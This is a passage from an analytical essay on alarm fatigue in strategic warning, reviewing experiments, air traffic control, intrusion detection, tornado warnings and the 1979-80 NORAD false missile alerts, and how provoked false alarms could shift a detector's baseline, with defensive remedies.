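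Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested whether false alarms still lead people to neglect alarms when they can check them. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant and could not verify its alarms. When 10% of alarms were true, students eventually answered about 16% of them all. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored nearly all of them, 16 answered some, and 3 answered nearly all. Ignoring alarms was often sensible, because students lost as many points for answering a false alarm as for missing a real one.

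In the second experiment, 80 other students could spend about eight seconds checking the underlying data before deciding. Neglect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, students checked most of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. However, they completed about a fifth less of their other work, at least when half or more of the alarms were false. Nearly doubling the checking time changed little, but giving students an extra task affected how they responded.

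The check in this experiment was always right, whereas another photograph of a base would only confirm that an adversary's extra trucks were there.

Manzey and colleagues also studied what people did when no alarm sounded. Students checked noticeably more often when 7% of these quiet periods contained a fault than when 2% did. They could adjust because they had learned how often the system missed faults from feedback during training and a table of results. When an adversary shapes the baseline, operators don't learn about the resulting misses until the attack comes, so they have no reason to become more suspicious before then.

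### Controllers and security analysts

Air traffic controllers receive an automatic alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 such alerts at five American facilities. Although 47% of the alerts were false, controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore real ones or respond late. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

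Five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect, but the explanation is convincing. Controllers were already watching the aircraft, so the alert was a second check. By contrast, a strategic-warning analyst responsible for a hundred bases may not have looked at a given base that day until the software flagged it.

Operators can leave an alert unanswered without neglecting it. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, and that many alerts were very brief. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in en-route control were nuisance alerts.

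Some systems have much higher false alarm rates. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace to be false. Two real alerts in 11 months are far too few to measure whether controllers neglect them. Nuclear warning systems also have too few real alerts to measure neglect.

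Computer-security analysts face similar proportions. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) asked participants, recruited mainly through university courses and mailing lists, to sort alarms about suspicious logins. One group saw 25 real and 25 false alarms, and the other saw 7 real and 43 false:

| | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
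| Participants analysed | 25 | 26 |
| Real alarms passed on (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Real alarms passed on (mean) | 78% | 69% |
| Passed-on alarms that were real (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Time taken (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The study found no significant drop in detection. But mean detection fell by nine percentage points, and with only seven real alarms in the second group, the experiment could easily have missed a decline. Sessions also lasted about an hour, too short to reproduce months of night shifts.

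Most of the drop from 80% to 33% occurred because the second group had many more false alarms to mistake for real ones, not because its judgement was worse. If the first group had sorted the second group's alarms with the same skill it showed on its own, only about 30% to 40% of the alarms it passed on would have been real. The false alarms more clearly slowed the second group down. An adversary who provokes alarms could therefore delay analysts without making them careless.

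An earlier experiment on malicious email, which the study cites, did find that people missed more attacks, but only when about 99% of messages were harmless. Attacks are similarly rare in strategic warning.

### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false warnings. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

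This is stronger evidence of harm than the battle statistics, in which false alerts were hard to separate from other deception. But places with many false warnings may differ in ways the statistical model did not account for, such as how well people can shelter.

False warnings probably do weaken the public's response somewhat, although surveys suggest otherwise. Four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States gave less reason to worry about complacency, and *Reconsidering The "Conventional Wisdom"* found that people who had experienced false weather alarms did not show the expected drop in perceived danger. But deaths and injuries are a better measure than surveys, because people can honestly say that they take tornadoes seriously and still wait a few minutes before going to the basement.

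### Missile warnings in 1979 and 1980

Missile-warning crews have more in common with air traffic controllers than with householders, because they are trained, on duty and able to compare several sources. In 1980, the US Senate's armed services committee asked two of its members to investigate a series of false alarms. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted how often duty officers at the main command posts held a "missile display conference", a call to evaluate unusual data:

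| | Routine conferences | Conferences on possible threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 |
| January to June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 |

Conferences averaged more than 4 a day in 1979 and about 12 a day in early 1980. The routine ones dealt with natural heat sources, harmless launches and changes to the sensors. In *False Missile Alerts*, a memorandum to President Carter, Defence Secretary Brown (1980) put Soviet test launches at about 50 to 60 a year. Duty officers dismissed most of these launches quickly because the missiles were heading in harmless directions.

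If a threat still seemed possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior officers. The highest level, a missile attack conference, would have included the president, but nobody had ever called one. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, lists five serious incidents:

| Date | Cause | Some of the responses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile | The Pentagon telephoned a White House aide at 4 a.m. |
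| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack data entered the live system | Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off |
| 15 March 1980 | One of four Soviet training launches seemed able to reach North America | Senior officers joined a conference |
| 3 June 1980 | A computer chip failed | Bomber crews started their engines |
| 6 June 1980 | The same fault recurred during testing | Some bomber crews started their engines again |

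GAO says all five false alarms led to threat assessment conferences, but Hart and Goldwater leave out the last one. Hart and Goldwater are probably right, because the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the day of that alarm, says staff contained it below the conference level.

The November alarm was the most convincing. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that the screens showed an all-out attack on American command centres, bombers and missiles. The pattern was plausible because it came from a simulation of such an attack. Staff rejected the alarm because satellites had not confirmed the attack after six minutes, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*.

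On 3 June, screens at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and eighteen seconds later they showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had detected nothing, but SAC still ordered its crews to start their engines. The display cleared and then showed land-based missiles. Soon the Pentagon's command post received a different false report.

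Staff had three reasons to reject the data: the satellites and radars had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and the command posts were being shown different attacks. Brown told Carter that staff had recognised the error within two or three minutes.

### Careless or practised?

These crews had much practice at rejecting false alarms but none at recognising a real attack. Their quick decisions in June show that they could use independent data well. They also took precautions before they were sure, and some bomber crews did so again three days later. These precautions suggest that the officers who ordered them still took alarms seriously.

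The repeat is weak evidence, however, because NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the fault, so its staff had reason to expect trouble.

Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, was less reassured. National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes him as saying after the November incident that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". His remark was about the government's attitude and is not evidence that duty officers had begun to ignore their screens. The archive also cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that the same errors could have been more dangerous during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Sagan was concerned about overreaction, which more false alarms might make more or less likely, depending on how much officers trusted their data.

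Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers, who had handled the bad data well, could have dealt with a real attack that followed it. This question is directly relevant to provoked false alarms. The investigation found "an air of confusion" even after staff had recognised the error. People searching for a fault have less attention for new information, much as Manzey's students did when they had an extra task.

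A computer fault is also easier to dismiss than anything an adversary would do with real missiles. The sensors showed nothing in June. On 15 March, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), they had detected real launches, and one missile's possible path covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers were familiar with launches from that area, but they still called a conference about this abnormal track.

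The 1979 and 1980 record therefore suggests that false alarms did more to give crews practice than to make them careless, at least when crews could check the data within minutes. It cannot show how often they would have missed an attack. False alarms continued after the repairs, as GAO told Congress in 1985.

### How tired operators change the baseline

Operators who receive too many alarms may raise the threshold. Suppose harmless events average 0 on some scale with a standard deviation of 1, and real preparations average 3 with the same spread. The table compares two thresholds for a command that watches 100 sites and scores each once a day. As before, preparations are under way on 1 day in 10,000 at each site:

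| | Threshold of 2.33 | Threshold of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 1% | 0.02% |
| False alarms across 100 sites | About 1 a day | About 1 every six weeks |
| Chance that an alarm is real | Under 1% | About 12% |
| Real preparations detected on a given day | 75% | 31% |

The operators get far fewer alarms, and each deserves much more attention. Everything they can see has improved, and only the figure in the last row, which they cannot measure, has got worse.

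Raising the threshold may still be right if people were ignoring most alarms. In this example, it is worthwhile only if operators become at least 2.4 times as likely to act on a real alarm, which is impossible if they already acted on half of the real alarms. American tornado forecasters have faced a similar trade-off. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported in 2017 that forecasters were missing more storms, after critics had blamed false alarms for deaths in 2011.

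Operators can also reduce alarms by marking events as harmless. A detector that normally excludes flagged observations from its training data may then include those events.

Suppose the detector learns from 100 observations and sets its threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their average. An adversary provokes ten alarms, each scoring 3. Analysts correctly decide that none is an attack, and the ten events replace ten ordinary ones in the training data. The average rises from 0 to 0.3 and the standard deviation from 1 to about 1.31, so the threshold becomes

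0.3 + 2.33 × 1.31 ≈ 3.35.

Detection falls from 75% to about 36%, even though nobody has changed any settings. If tired operators had also raised the alarm threshold to 3.5 standard deviations, the detector would catch only about 3% of real preparations.

In this way, provoked false alarms can shape the baseline. Unlike in the slow attacks described earlier, the adversary doesn't need to stay below the alarm line, because analysts themselves accept the flagged events as normal. Automated triage, in which software dismisses alarms before a person sees them, could make this worse. Software trained on tired analysts' decisions will reproduce those decisions on every shift.

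### Alarms that give a likelihood

An alarm could give a probability or a level of concern instead of just sounding. With the thresholds above, scores from 2.33 to 3.5 could produce an amber alarm and higher scores a red one, much as Ukraine now grades its air-raid alerts. Almost all false alarms would be amber, but 44% of real preparations would also produce an amber alarm. If analysts came to ignore amber alarms, they would again detect only 31% of real preparations.

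The experimental evidence is mixed. In a dissertation on collision alerts, Colcombe found that likelihood alerts did not make up for the drawbacks of a lower threshold. But in a laboratory forecasting game, combining a probability with a recommended action kept most of the advantages of giving either alone.

In nuclear warning, the probability would be doubtful, because engineers have no real attack preparations to calibrate it on and an adversary could change the scores that harmless events receive. It would be more honest to show how unusual the activity is and which independent sources agree.

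Changing how an alarm sounds may also help. Fallon (2004) found in *Combating Cry Wolf* that people reacted more appropriately to spoken alarms that seemed urgent. But an adversary who can trigger the urgent alarm at will can teach people to ignore it too.

### Unannounced tests

Supervisors can add simulated preparations to an analyst's queue and see whether the analyst catches them. The login experiment used a simple version of this check, in which two of the 52 alarms contained instructions on which answer to choose. The researchers excluded one participant who answered one of these incorrectly.

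Regular tests would also give analysts more alarms that call for action. If supervisors add 25 tests to every 100 alarms, of which 1 is real, about 1 in 5 of the combined alarms deserves a full response. People who match their responses to that share should then neglect fewer alarms, though nobody in these studies tried this. Tests measure performance only roughly. An analyst who catches all 20 tests could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14%.

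Test data can be dangerous in missile-attack warning, as November 1979 showed. NORAD later built a separate site for testing software. The June alarms also began with test messages, which NORAD sent constantly to check its lines. These had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the faulty chip changed some zeros to 2s. Engineers then redesigned the line checks to contain no missile numbers. A test of an analyst, however, has to look real, so it should stay inside the analyst's office, with a supervisor ready to reveal it before anyone alerts forces.

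### Standing down without retraining

A duty officer who ends an alert has decided that no attack is under way. Whether the detector should treat similar activity as normal from now on is a separate decision, and a single "harmless" button should not record both. The officer could end the alert immediately and put the event in a separate file. Other analysts could later decide whether to add it to the training data, after measuring how far all the changes they have accepted depart from a fixed reference.

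In the example, excluding the ten provoked events from the training data would hold detection at 75%, but the same activity would continue to raise alarms. If an adversary carried out that activity at all 100 sites, operators would face about ten extra alarms a day, so a defence against baseline shaping can make alarm fatigue worse.

Operators can limit that fatigue by making the first response to an alarm less drastic. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had to alert the bomber force at any sign of a missile attack. Afterwards, the officer usually had to compare NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. That change made false alarms less disruptive without making the satellites or radars less sensitive.
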